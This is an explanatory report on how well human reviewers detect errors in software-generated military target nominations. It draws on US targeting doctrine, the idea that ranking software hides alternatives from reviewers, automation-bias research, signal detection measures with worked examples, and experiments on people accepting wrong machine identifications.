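# Human reviewers' ability to detect errors in machine target nominations

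## What must a reviewer of a machine-nominated target check?

Target review is the check that military staff make after a target is proposed and before a commander decides whether to attack it. In several armed forces, software now makes some of these proposals. A target nomination here is a proposal, produced wholly or partly by software, to treat a person, object or place as a military target. The software is a decision-support system, which sorts data and makes recommendations but leaves the decision to a person. The reviewer is the analyst or officer who checks a nomination before it goes forward. The reviewer's detection rate, the share of wrong nominations they reject, matters most when nobody later in the chain re-examines the evidence.

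The best-known American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which brings many data sources into one display. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* (2026), from the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, lists the jobs that Maven's tools perform or assist with: fusing intelligence, classifying and tracking objects and people, ranking courses of action, matching weapons to targets, estimating collateral damage and assessing the strike afterwards. Several of these jobs come after the nomination, at points where one would expect a human check, so a reviewer may be comparing one machine output with another.

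### From sensor record to commander's decision

The most detailed public account of human target review is American. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out a six-phase targeting cycle, and their *Target Development Standards* (2016) specifies the checks. Aftergood's *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (2016), written when the standards were new to the public, highlighted the standards' warning that careless target development can, in extreme cases, do strategic harm to the United States and its allies. A later edition is now in force, but American targeting staff still learn the same steps. The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) allots one hour to the lesson that covers vetting and validation and another to collateral damage estimation. None of its lesson titles or objectives mentions nominations from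 software.

In an invented case, a drone photographs a long, low warehouse at the edge of a town, and an old database record lists the site as military property. Software combines the photograph and the record, then labels the site "munitions store" and gives its position and perhaps a confidence score, which is a number or word estimating how likely the label is to be correct.

An analyst opens a target folder, an electronic file of imagery, intelligence, planning notes and legal information on the target. The analyst must establish what the target is, what it does for the enemy and exactly where it is. Under the 2016 standards, someone at the command then independently checks that the file is complete and properly documented, and sends it back with detailed reasons if it fails.

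Vetting comes next, to check whether the description is true. Four intelligence agencies normally take part: the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency. They review nine elements of the file, including the target's identity, location, function and significance, the effect planners expect from attacking it, and the sources for all of this. Each agency concurs, concurs with comments, does not concur, or abstains. It votes only within its own discipline, so the National Security Agency's vote covers signals intelligence but not photographs. The agencies have ten working days for a routine request, which covers about twenty targets, and at most 48 hours for an expedited one.

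Validation checks whether an attack on the building, as described, fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. A legal adviser makes a recommendation and a senior officer decides. Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies. The agencies leave these concerns out of their vetting votes. This keeps the factual question separate, but it also means the lawyer relies on the description that vetting has left standing. If the warehouse described as a munitions store actually holds flour, sound legal reasoning will not reveal the error.

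Staff estimate collateral damage while they match weapons to the target, and the commander then approves a prioritised list. Targets that turn up during the current day's operations go through dynamic targeting, in which much of this has to happen in far less time.

An objection at the vetting stage does not stop a strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in 2018 that the agencies' responses do not affect the commander's authority to attack. They described vetting as optional, for targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation or a possible civilian use, because vetting everything would overstretch the agencies. In 2016 they had told commanders that the importance of vetting "cannot be overstated" and had advised against skipping it. The two positions are just about compatible, but the earlier advice is hard to follow at speed. RUSI cites claims that American forces struck more than 1,000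 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. At twenty to a session, 1,000 targets would fill fifty vetting sessions. The targets may still have been vetted, since planners may have built up the lists over years, but in that case some of the files may have been out of date. RUSI's analysts say it remains unclear how much human oversight there was in Iran.

### What would expose a wrong nomination

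Reviewers have the best chance of catching an error when the software has misidentified an object. If it labels a water tanker a missile launcher, a sharper image, a second angle or a few minutes of video will usually settle the matter, and the reviewer normally has at least the original image. Buildings are harder to check than vehicles because the roof hides most of what happens inside. A warehouse full of flour can look the same as one full of shells. Telling them apart takes a record of traffic over several weeks, an intercepted order, or a report from someone who has been inside, and the reviewer sees that evidence only if somebody collected it and the analyst put it in the folder.

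When the target is an individual, a reviewer must check that the nomination identifies the right person. The nomination depends on a series of links, for example that a name goes with a phone, that the phone is in a particular house, and that the man is carrying it tonight. Any link can be wrong, because phones change hands and two men can share a name, yet the screen will still show a match. To find the mistake, the reviewer needs a second identification that doesn't depend on the same link, such as a face, a voice or an informant's account, and has one only when another source happens to cover the same man. The vetting rules partly allow for this by requiring an agency to abstain and explain why if it has no expertise on the type of target or no intelligence to check the file against. An abstention therefore means that the agency could not check the target, but one concurrence and three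 abstentions may look like a target to which nobody objected. The Joint Chiefs of Staff forbid staff to record a missing vote as an abstention, and require them to tell the commander, or the officer who validates in the commander's place, that it is missing.

A reviewer can identify the right building and still miss an error in its coordinates. If the image is misplaced on the map grid, the marker will still appear on the correct building. Finding the error requires measuring the position again against current positioning data and checking that the mapping agency has not withdrawn the reference imagery as inaccurate. Under the 2016 standards, only certified analysts may take this measurement, and the record includes its margin of error and the name of a quality controller. Most other reviewers have to trust the resulting figures.

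A nomination that was once correct may now be wrong because a barracks has become a clinic or a fighter has gone home. Only recent evidence will reveal this. The record normally carries a date, which shows how old the information is but not whether anything has changed since, and the reviewer can ask for newer pictures. Each American command sets its own limit on the age of the intelligence behind a target, and a target that exceeds the limit should come off the list until staff have vetted and validated it again. For aimpoints, the exact spots at which weapons are directed, the recommended interval between re-examinations is five years, and each re-examination includes a check of current imagery to confirm that the building still has the function listed in the record. A sample entry in the standards, included to teach analysts the format, shows a man being removed from a target list eight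 weeks after his death. RUSI considers faulty historical data the apparent cause of the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

Reviewers cannot detect some of these errors from the screen, however careful they are. If the display would look the same whether a warehouse held shells or flour, closer attention will not help. A more suspicious reviewer will reject more of these wrong nominations, but will reject correct ones at the same rate. In signal detection terms, the reviewer's rejection threshold has shifted while sensitivity (d′) has stayed at zero. Catching more of these errors without rejecting more correct nominations requires another source of information, or a delay long enough to obtain one.

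### Options that never reach the reviewer

Omissions from the list are even harder to detect, because the reviewer sees nothing to question. Talbert (2026) named this problem in *The Triage Trap*. Software searches far more imagery than people could, ranks what it finds, and passes only the top of the ranking to a human. Talbert distinguishes this from ordinary overtrust, in which a commander sees several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the one the machine ranks highest. In the triage trap, the commander never sees the other candidates, so the task becomes approving the only option on the screen. The missing item could be a more important target, an innocent explanation for the same signals, or the option of not striking at all.

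Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes a training exercise in which a system monitored a hotel's cameras for a role-player. The man lowered his head, put on a simple disguise and left by a side door. The software had not learned to match that posture, so it demoted the side-door camera and promoted feeds where it had more confident matches. When another sensor suggested that the man had gone, an analyst manually rewound the footage and recognised him by his slightly uneven walk. The cue to check came from outside the camera ranking, and without it, even careful review of the promoted feeds would not have found him.

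That is one anecdote in an opinion article, and it gives no idea of how often such things happen. There is also a fair objection to the whole argument, which is that staffs have always filtered. The American procedure is itself a funnel, from first nominations to candidate targets to validated targets to the commander's prioritised list, and commanders have never seen everything that fell out on the way. But the funnel leaves a trail. A nomination that fails its first review goes back with reasons, and staff who take a target off a validated list must record why and when. A ranking algorithm need leave no such note for the thousands of items it places below the cut. (Neither does an analyst who simply never thinks of an alternative, so the contrast is one of degree.)

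The usual measure of reviewers, their detection rate, also does not capture this trap because it counts only the targets the system nominates. A reviewer could reject every wrong nomination and still approve a strike that a fuller list would have shown to be pointless. Talbert therefore does not expect scepticism or training to solve the problem, and wants doctrine to specify when a system must display competing hypotheses, alternative targets or its own uncertainty, even if that takes longer. The proposal exempts missile defence, where there may be only seconds to act. The case for accepting the delay looks strong for planned strikes, where there is more time.

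### Errors of judgement at the screen

People can have the right evidence in front of them and still misuse it. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, even when other evidence contradicts it. It leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a wrong machine recommendation, as when an analyst approves a "troop carrier" although the video beside the label shows families boarding a bus. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when nobody notices the clinic next door to the target because no warning appeared.

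Algorithm aversion is the rejection of correct machine advice. For example, an analyst might reject a real launcher because the software had earlier mistaken an ambulance for one. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, treats aversion as the counterpart of automation bias, since in both cases the user's trust does not match what the system can do. Efforts to reduce one can easily cause the other.

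Romeo and Conti also cite an earlier review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which concluded that people are more likely to trust automation too much when it is harder to verify that it is working correctly. The research here concerns fields such as health care and public administration, and whether it holds for targeting staff is an open question. If it does, reviewers would rely most on the software when the file gives them the least to check it against, as when they must confirm the identity of the man using a phone.

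Two further weaknesses affect reviewers whether or not they trust the machine. Anchoring is the tendency to shift a judgement towards the first value or answer seen. For example, if the software estimates five people in a building, an analyst who would have counted twelve unaided might settle on eight. The vigilance decrement is the decline in detection the longer someone spends on a monitoring task. Late in a shift, an analyst might miss a mislabelled lorry that she would have caught at the start.

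### Approving a target and arguing against it

Under ordinary approval, the reviewer confirms or declines a nomination and is finished once they have determined whether the file meets the standard. A reviewer with an adversarial mandate has the same power to reject, but also has an explicit duty to look for reasons why the nomination is wrong, and must complete that search however good the file looks.

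American vetting is closer to ordinary approval. An agency must give its rationale only if it disagrees with a file, so objecting takes more work than agreeing, and nothing in the vetting rules tells an agency to build the case against a target. Talbert sees the same danger in software design, where approval becomes the default if it takes five clicks to question a target and one to approve it. Planning adds to the pressure to approve, because a rejection may upset plans well beyond that target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution commanders that removing one seemingly isolated target from a list can make the whole list ineffective.

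People use "adversarial" loosely for three arrangements that work in different ways. The easiest to set up is an instruction to look for errors. The analyst, screen and file stay the same, but the task changes from "confirm this" to "find what is wrong with this". Unless the instruction leads the analyst to gather more evidence, it cannot reveal an error that is undetectable from the file, and it may only make the analyst more willing to reject any nomination.

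A devil's advocate is a separate person appointed to argue against the target. This person need not believe the objections and does not make the decision. Any benefit depends on the decision-maker, who must tell a sound objection from one raised only because the role required it.

In an independent second review, another person judges the nomination without knowing the first reviewer's verdict. This is not an adversarial mandate unless a command also tells the second reviewer to look for faults. A second review helps because two people may make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer misses 30 per cent of wrong nominations and rejects 10 per cent of correct ones. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss only 9 per cent of wrong nominations. But if either reviewer can stop a nomination, the false-rejection rate (the share of correct nominations rejected) rises to 19 per cent. If both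 reviewers read the same outdated record, they will tend to miss the same errors, and the second review will add little.

The agency votes in American vetting are the nearest published example, but they fall short of the definition. Each agency judges only questions within its own discipline, so four concurrences are four partial checks, and the rules do not require an agency to vote before it sees the other votes. Talbert recommends that whoever finds a target should not also authorise the attack. This brings in a second person, but that person starts from a target that a colleague and a machine have already put forward.

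## How is a reviewer's error detection measured?

A detection rate means little on its own, since a reviewer who rejects every nomination will catch every wrong one. It has to be read alongside the number of correct nominations the reviewer turned down. Each review has one of four outcomes:

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination is wrong | Error caught | Error missed |
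| Nomination is correct | Target lost | Target correctly approved |

The detection rate comes from the top row and the false-rejection rate from the bottom row. The other two shares follow by subtraction, so these two rates fully describe the reviewer's performance. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, warns that researchers still commonly test people on only one kind of item. If a test contains only wrong nominations, an analyst who rejects them all may be very perceptive, or may be someone who would reject correct nominations too.

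### Separating skill from readiness to reject

Statisticians and psychologists developed modern signal detection theory in the early 1950s to analyse judgements based on noisy evidence. Applied to target review, the theory assumes that each file raises some doubt in the reviewer's mind. Wrong nominations raise more doubt on average, but the two ranges overlap because a wrong nomination may have a tidy file and a correct one may have a blurred photograph. The theory represents these ranges as two bell curves of equal width, with the curve for wrong nominations further to the right. The reviewer rejects any file whose doubt exceeds the rejection threshold, which is drawn as a vertical line across both curves.

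Sensitivity is the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-rejection rate)

The position of the threshold, relative to the midpoint between the peaks, is:

c = −½ [z(detection rate) + z(false-rejection rate)]

Here z is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution. It converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer can't tell correct nominations from wrong ones, as with the warehouse that looks the same whether it holds flour or shells. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to reject, and a negative c means they reject readily.

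Wixted uses an invented memory test to show why the ability to tell old from new should be measured separately from the readiness to say yes. One person correctly classifies 84 per cent of the faces they have seen before and 84 per cent of the new ones. Another recognises 98 per cent of the old faces but also claims to recognise half of the new ones, and so averages 74 per cent correct. Both have a d′ of 2, which means their memories are equally good, but the second person is more willing to say yes.

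Instructions can have the same effect. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) cites research in which the definition of reasonable doubt given to jurors changed their willingness to convict, but not their ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. An adversarial mandate could likewise change reviewers' willingness to reject nominations without changing their ability to tell wrong nominations from correct ones.

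Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who supervise AI. They make a theoretical argument and report no experiment. Laws and guidelines in many countries call for "effective" oversight, and they argue that reliable error detection is crucial to it. They therefore want researchers to study what affects an overseer's sensitivity separately from what affects their response bias, the tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive. They look for these influences in the task, the system and the person. For a target reviewer, influences might include the minutes available per file, whether the display includes the original imagery, and the analyst's training.

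Langer and colleagues also count unfair outputs as errors, and point out that someone must choose a standard of fairness before anyone can detect a breach of it. The same problem arises in targeting when people disagree about who may lawfully be attacked.

A later framework, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), treats monitoring in the same way but assesses oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. d′ and c don't account for severity, so a missed error has the same weight whether the wrongly nominated building is a school or an empty shed.

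Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, measured both quantities in an experiment with 290 people in the UK. Participants judged whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone and others had help from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendation said yes on less evidence than people working alone. Their c was lower by 0.19, or by 0.34 when an explanation came with the recommendation, while d′ and overall accuracy did not differ significantly. Saying yes meant accepting a theme, so the counterpart in target review is an analyst who needs more doubt before rejecting a nomination. Participants who knew more about the task discriminated better, but their thresholds were no different. Word puzzles are very different from drone footage, and each person made only 20 judgements, but a study that recorded accuracy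 alone would have missed the change in threshold.

### A worked example with 1,000 nominations

In an invented example, software nominates 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer goes through them under the ordinary approval process, then through a comparable batch after being told to find faults.

| | Ordinary approval | Told to find faults |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong nominations rejected | 40 of 100 | 65 of 100 |
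| Correct nominations rejected | 45 of 900 | 135 of 900 |
| d′ | 1.39 | 1.42 |
| c | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| Wrong targets among those approved | 60 of 915 (6.6%) | 35 of 800 (4.4%) |
| Decisions that were right | 89.5% | 83.0% |

For ordinary approval, z(0.40) is −0.25 and z(0.05) is −1.64, which gives a d′ of 1.39. The instruction to find faults leads to 25 more catches but hardly changes d′. If the reviewer had kept the same d′ and only lowered the threshold until they rejected 15 per cent of correct nominations, they would have caught 64 errors. Better discrimination therefore accounts for about one of the 25 extra catches. Catching 65 errors while rejecting only 45 correct nominations would have required a d′ of about 2.03.

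Overall accuracy, shown in the last row, is a poor measure of error detection when errors are rare. It falls as the reviewer catches more errors, and someone who approved all 1,000 files without reading them would score 90 per cent, higher than either review.

Real reviewers can also do worse than the machine they are checking. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify recorded heart sounds with an AI's help. While the AI was right 90 per cent of the time, the participants were right 81 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that oversight succeeds if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person unaided. Both tests are useful, but scoring them by accuracy counts a wrongful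 strike and a lost target as equally bad.

The conclusion that the reviewer is "hardly better" also assumes that the two bell curves have the same width. Stanislaw and Todorov consider that assumption particularly suspect, and researchers cannot test it with approve-or-reject decisions alone. In target review, a specific reason to doubt it is that some errors are not visible in the file. Suppose that these make up 50 of the 100 wrong nominations, and that the reviewer rejects them only as often as correct ones. Under ordinary approval, the 40 catches would then include about 37 of the visible errors and only two or three of the invisible ones. Lowering the threshold to the fault-finding level would raise the total to about 53, well short of 64. A reviewer who reached 65 would therefore have become more skilled, perhaps by opening a source they had previously ignored. Researchers could compare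 the curves' widths if reviewers rated their doubt on a scale, say from 1 to 6, instead of only approving or rejecting.

### When more rejections are worth the cost

A lower threshold can be worthwhile even if skill stays the same. In the example, assuming that forces attack every approved target, the instruction to find faults prevents 25 wrongful strikes but loses 90 more legitimate targets. The change is worthwhile if a wrongful strike is more than 3.6 times as bad as a lost target (90 ÷ 25). Many people would put the ratio far higher when the wrong target is a family home and the lost one is a warehouse that could be attacked next week. A ratio above 3.6 is less obvious when the lost target is a launcher about to fire. Some rejected targets also return once an analyst has improved the file, which makes rejecting them less harmful.

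The best threshold depends on how common wrong nominations are, on the reviewer's d′ and on how the harm from mistakes compares with the benefit of correct decisions, as *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out for classifying targets. If 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, d′ is 1.39 and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the ideal reviewer would reject only about 19 of the wrong nominations and 10 of the correct ones. The threshold under ordinary approval is ideal if a wrongful strike is about 2.4 times as bad as a lost target, and the fault-finding threshold is ideal if it is about 5.7 times as bad.

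If the reviewer's rates stay the same, finding faults loses more legitimate targets for each wrongful strike it prevents as the software improves. When only one nomination in 100 is wrong, it prevents two or three wrongful strikes per 1,000 nominations and loses 99 legitimate targets, which raises the break-even ratio from 3.6 to about 40. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a mathematical model to reach a related result, that people should accept advice more readily when the AI is more accurate than they are. The model only addresses accuracy, though, and a commander who thinks a wrongful strike is much worse than a lost target has reason to want more rejections than accuracy alone would justify.

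Stanislaw and Todorov describe a way to limit the false alarms that a low threshold produces. After researchers found that radiologists disagreed about the same X-rays partly because they used different thresholds, instructors told them to go through all the images with a low threshold and then re-examine the positive ones more strictly. Here, that would mean re-examining the 200 files that the fault-finding reviewer rejected. This would recover many of the lost targets only if better evidence were available for the second review.

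### How large a trial would have to be

Suppose a command wants to know whether a new instruction raises the detection rate from 60 to 75 per cent. By the usual standards, the trial should have at most a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and an 80 per cent chance of finding this one if it exists. The number of wrong nominations needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ (0.75 − 0.60)² ≈ 150

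If one nomination in ten is wrong, each group has to review about 1,500 nominations, or 3,000 in all. That equals 150 routine American vetting requests.

Even this sample is too small, because the formula assumes that every decision is independent. One reviewer's decisions tend to resemble each other, since an analyst who is suspicious one day will probably be suspicious the next. The standard correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wrong nominations each reviewer sees and ρ is the correlation between decisions by the same person. With 15 wrong nominations each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.4. Each group then needs 360 wrong nominations, which means 24 reviewers and 3,600 files. Having the same people work under both instructions would reduce these numbers, but reviewers who are first told to look for faults may keep doing so after the instructions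 change.

Showing whether d′ has changed is harder still. In the worked example, with 1,000 nominations under each instruction, the margin of error on the difference in d′ is about ±0.4, so the observed difference of 0.03 is consistent with a substantial gain or loss in skill.

Scores for individual reviewers are even less reliable. A reviewer who catches all ten wrong nominations they see has a detection rate of 1, for which z is infinite. The adjustment Wixted recommends replaces that rate with 0.95, so catching ten errors instead of nine raises d′ by 0.36. In the heart-sound experiment, each participant saw only one wrong AI answer in the block where the AI was most reliable.

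Organisations therefore have an incentive to use a cheaper method. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts such trials with checklists, which ask, for example, whether the overseer has had training and whether a stop button exists. The paper is about the EU's AI Act, which exempts military systems, but military organisations have the same incentive. A unit could pass such a checklist even if its reviewers caught no errors. Trials may need repeating whenever the software or staff change.

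### Why operations rarely supply the figures

Experimenters can count all four outcomes because they know the right answers in advance. After a real strike, the truth often stays unknown. The Intercept (2021) reported that American investigators inspected the site in 16 per cent of 228 inquiries into civilian casualties. The Intercept (2020) reported that investigators interviewed civilian witnesses in 21.5 per cent of the inquiries covered by a human rights report. The same article described an unpublished Pentagon study of strikes in Afghanistan. In 90 per cent of the cases analysed, the first aerial damage assessment had missed civilian casualties that ground forces later found. This figure can't be taken as the error rate for all strikes, because the study may have concentrated on cases that ground forces had reason to investigate. It does show how limited an aerial view is as evidence,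 and the reviewer often had only that view to begin with.

Some errors come to light much later. The Pentagon at first reported that its August 2021 drone strike in Kabul had killed only an Islamic State target, and admitted the mistake after journalists investigated. An analyst scoring reviewers that week would have counted the strike's approval as correct. In Ramadi, Iraq, in 2015, American forces struck a building after watching a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into it. A military review found that the object was a child, The New York Times reported.

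Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *“Mistakes” in War*, examined the best collection of such cases, more than 1,300 confidential American casualty assessments. They criticise the assessments for relying on inadequate video and incomplete strike logs, and for letting units investigate themselves. Even a complete set would be a poor measure of target review, because civilians can die beside a correctly identified target, and a strike on a wrongly nominated one may kill nobody. If a flour warehouse is mistaken for a munitions store and struck at night, when nobody is inside, there is little reason to check afterwards what it held.

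Investigators may also disagree about what counts as an error. After strikes at Baghuz, Syria, in 2019, American commanders counted sixteen fighters and four civilians among the dead. They did not classify another sixty people as civilians, partly on the grounds that women and children in the Islamic State sometimes took up arms. The reviewers may have missed four errors or dozens, depending on how those sixty people are classified.

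Even less is known about rejected nominations. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of a bank, which learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. Similarly, a command that declines to strike a building seldom sends anyone to find out what was inside, so it cannot tell whether the reviewer caught an error or rejected a valid target. Statistical methods can partly compensate for the missing outcomes, but *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns of a further complication when the decision-maker had information that was not recorded. This would happen if an analyst rejected a target after an unrecorded phone call to a colleague.

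So a command can at best estimate the share of approved targets that turned out to be wrong, which was 6.6 or 4.4 per cent in the worked example. That share is weak evidence of how well the reviewer detects errors, because a reviewer who approved everything would also produce 4.4 per cent if the software made only 44 errors per 1,000 nominations.

Without reliable answers, it is also hard to prove that a reviewer relied too heavily on the machine. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) concludes that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now. Better investigations would help if their results reached the people who review targets. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, an independent assessment, argues that examining harm after a strike helps forces learn, although some in the department treat such examinations as secondary to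 prevention. Just Security's *Why the US Military Needs to Rethink How It Investigates Civilian Harm* adds that the way the military records its investigations gives commands little opportunity to learn from one another.

A command could measure a reviewer's detection rate without waiting for the truth about each strike if it placed seeded errors, nominations it knows to be wrong, among the real ones. To calculate d′, it would also have to plant nominations it knows to be correct and count how many the reviewer rejects.

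## How often do people accept a wrong identification from a machine?

In laboratory experiments, the share of people who accept a wrong answer from a machine ranges from under one in ten to nearly all. Researchers can measure this because they plant the wrong answers themselves, as a command could do by seeding errors. The results vary partly because people behaved differently and partly because each team chose what to count. The participants were mostly students, pilots, teachers and members of the public, and the closest to targeting staff were officer cadets.

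### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 experiment in which 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, had to decide whether planes were friendly or hostile from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, the cadets did ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. Five of these ten rounds were easier, because the cadets could still see enough to work out the answer.

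After most answers, the cadet saw a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change the first answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right, so it was wrong about half the time. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All the civilians had attended university and were 25 or younger.

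The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice. Cadets switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 20 of 516 rounds, or 3.9 per cent. Civilians did so in 143 of 1,592, or 9.0 per cent. Both totals include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which the AI was wrong, a statistical model predicts rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, and attitudes to and background in AI. These rates are roughly double the raw ones because only about half the rounds had wrong advice, and they are the better guide to how often people accept a machine's wrong identification. The cadets' predicted rate rests on few cases, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent.

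Even these higher rates leave out many of the wrong identifications that went uncorrected. They count only people who began with the right answer and abandoned it, not those who made the same mistake as the AI from the start. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and civilians 52 per cent, barely better than chance. Suppose their first answers in the easier rounds were equally accurate. Faced with 100 wrong AI identifications, the cadets would have started with 77 right answers and given up 8, leaving 69, while the civilians would have started with 52 and given up 18, leaving 34. On this rough estimate, the cadets' detection rate is 35 points higher, with 25 of those points coming from being better at recognising aircraft and only 10 from resisting the machine. The true detection rates were probably lower for both groups, because in the practice rounds there was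 no time limit and nothing was hidden.

Kahn and colleagues also counted rejections of correct advice, which made up 44.4 per cent of the cadets' rounds and 45.1 per cent of the civilians'. They conclude that people ignored good advice far more often than they followed bad advice, but the figures do not support so strong a conclusion. If the AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds, the 229 rejections would mean that they turned down almost nine in ten pieces of correct advice. The count probably includes cadets who had already given the correct answer and kept it. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

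The cadets did pay attention to how well tested the adviser was. The screen described some advisers as having had "extensive testing and training" and others as still being tested. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds with the first kind and 4.6 per cent with the second, counting AI and human advisers together. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference to them. The young civilians hardly reacted to either distinction. (The levels are uncertain, since the paper's summary tables put overall switching about twice as high as its text does.)

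Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and the cadets did respond sensibly to what they were told, but it did not help them. The researchers randomised accuracy separately from the description, so the adviser described as well tested was wrong as often as the one described as untested. An analyst who relies on a system's good test record runs a similar risk if it was tested in different terrain or against a different enemy.

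It is unclear why the cadets did better. West Point teaches decision-making and the use of AI, and the researchers suggest that this helped. But the groups also differed in nationality, in the proportion of men (72 per cent of cadets, 43 per cent of civilians) and in survey year, which may matter because chatbots became commonplace between 2022 and 2025. The cadets were volunteers who spent about twelve minutes on the survey for a small amount of course credit, and no lives depended on their answers. The experiment also tested only errors of commission. Participants who received no advice could not revise their answers, so the experiment could not show whether they would miss something the machine had failed to flag.

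### Familiarity with AI

The civilian sample came from a larger study by Horowitz and Kahn (2023), *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, in which about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, did the same task. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted chance of changing an answer on an AI's advice was 20 per cent among people with the least background, 25 per cent in the middle of the scale and 16 per cent at the top. The researchers compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

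However, the measure counted every change of answer, whether the AI's advice led a participant to correct a mistake or to abandon a right answer. The fall at the top of the scale could therefore mean that knowledgeable people resist bad advice or that they ignore good advice. A supplementary analysis is more informative. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that were improvements rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as their AI background increased. There were also few participants at the top of the scale, as only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

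In this larger sample, the description of the adviser did affect how often people changed their answers. They changed them more often for a well-tested adviser, and most often when that adviser was a human analyst. When the adviser was still in testing, they changed them more often for an AI than for a human. The description had most effect on people who already trusted AI and on those who were good at the task. Participants with perfect practice scores followed a well-tested AI about 20 per cent of the time and a less tested one 16 per cent. Those who had failed every practice round changed their answers more than 25 per cent of the time, at a fairly constant rate however the AI was described. If targeting staff behave in the same way, warnings that a system is immature will have least effect on the weakest reviewers.

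### Robot advice in simulated drone strikes

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much higher rates. They ran two simulations of drone warfare, one with 135 people in a laboratory and one with 423 online. In each of twelve rounds, participants saw eight greyscale images for about two-thirds of a second apiece, each marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

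When the robot disagreed with them, participants reversed their answer 58.3 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 67.3 per cent in the second. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the first and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent in the second, which is worse than guessing. The robot had told them at the start that it could make mistakes, and the instructions had reminded them that errors could kill children.

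These reversal rates include cases where the robot correctly objected to a wrong answer. The accuracy figures in the first experiment imply that people reversed their answers after about 53 per cent of the robot's wrong objections and about 72 per cent of its right ones, so they could distinguish the two to some extent. In the second experiment, they reversed their answers after roughly two-thirds of the wrong objections.

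The robot's appearance had little effect. In the online experiment, participants reversed their first answer 67.9 per cent of the time for a talking humanoid and 65.1 per cent for a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box. This makes the result more relevant to targeting software, which usually has no face or voice. Participants' uncertainty mattered more, as those who reversed had rated their confidence in their first answer at about 50 out of 100, against about 66 for those who did not.

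Holbrook and colleagues say that their task bears no resemblance to real military identification, and that they wanted only to create a sense of grave stakes. Nothing in the photographs distinguished enemies from civilians. Participants had only a fading memory of a symbol to go on, and nobody told them how well they or the robot were doing. Someone in that position, who could not know that the robot was guessing, might reasonably defer to it because it could have a better memory.

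*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) defends a stricter definition, under which a person shows automation bias only if evidence against the machine's answer was available to them. The bias is weak if they do not consult that evidence, and strong if they see it and follow the machine anyway. It is debatable whether many of the reversals in the drone simulation meet this definition. The participants still gave wrong answers, however, and that is what matters in target review. A reviewer who has only the software's output to link a phone to a particular man is in much the same position as these participants, while one who can compare a vehicle with a sharp photograph is closer to the cadets.

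### When the machine answers first

The cadets and the drone-simulation participants gave their own answers before they saw any advice. Target reviewers normally see the machine's nomination before they make a judgment. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a US Army Research Laboratory report, compares experiments that used each order.

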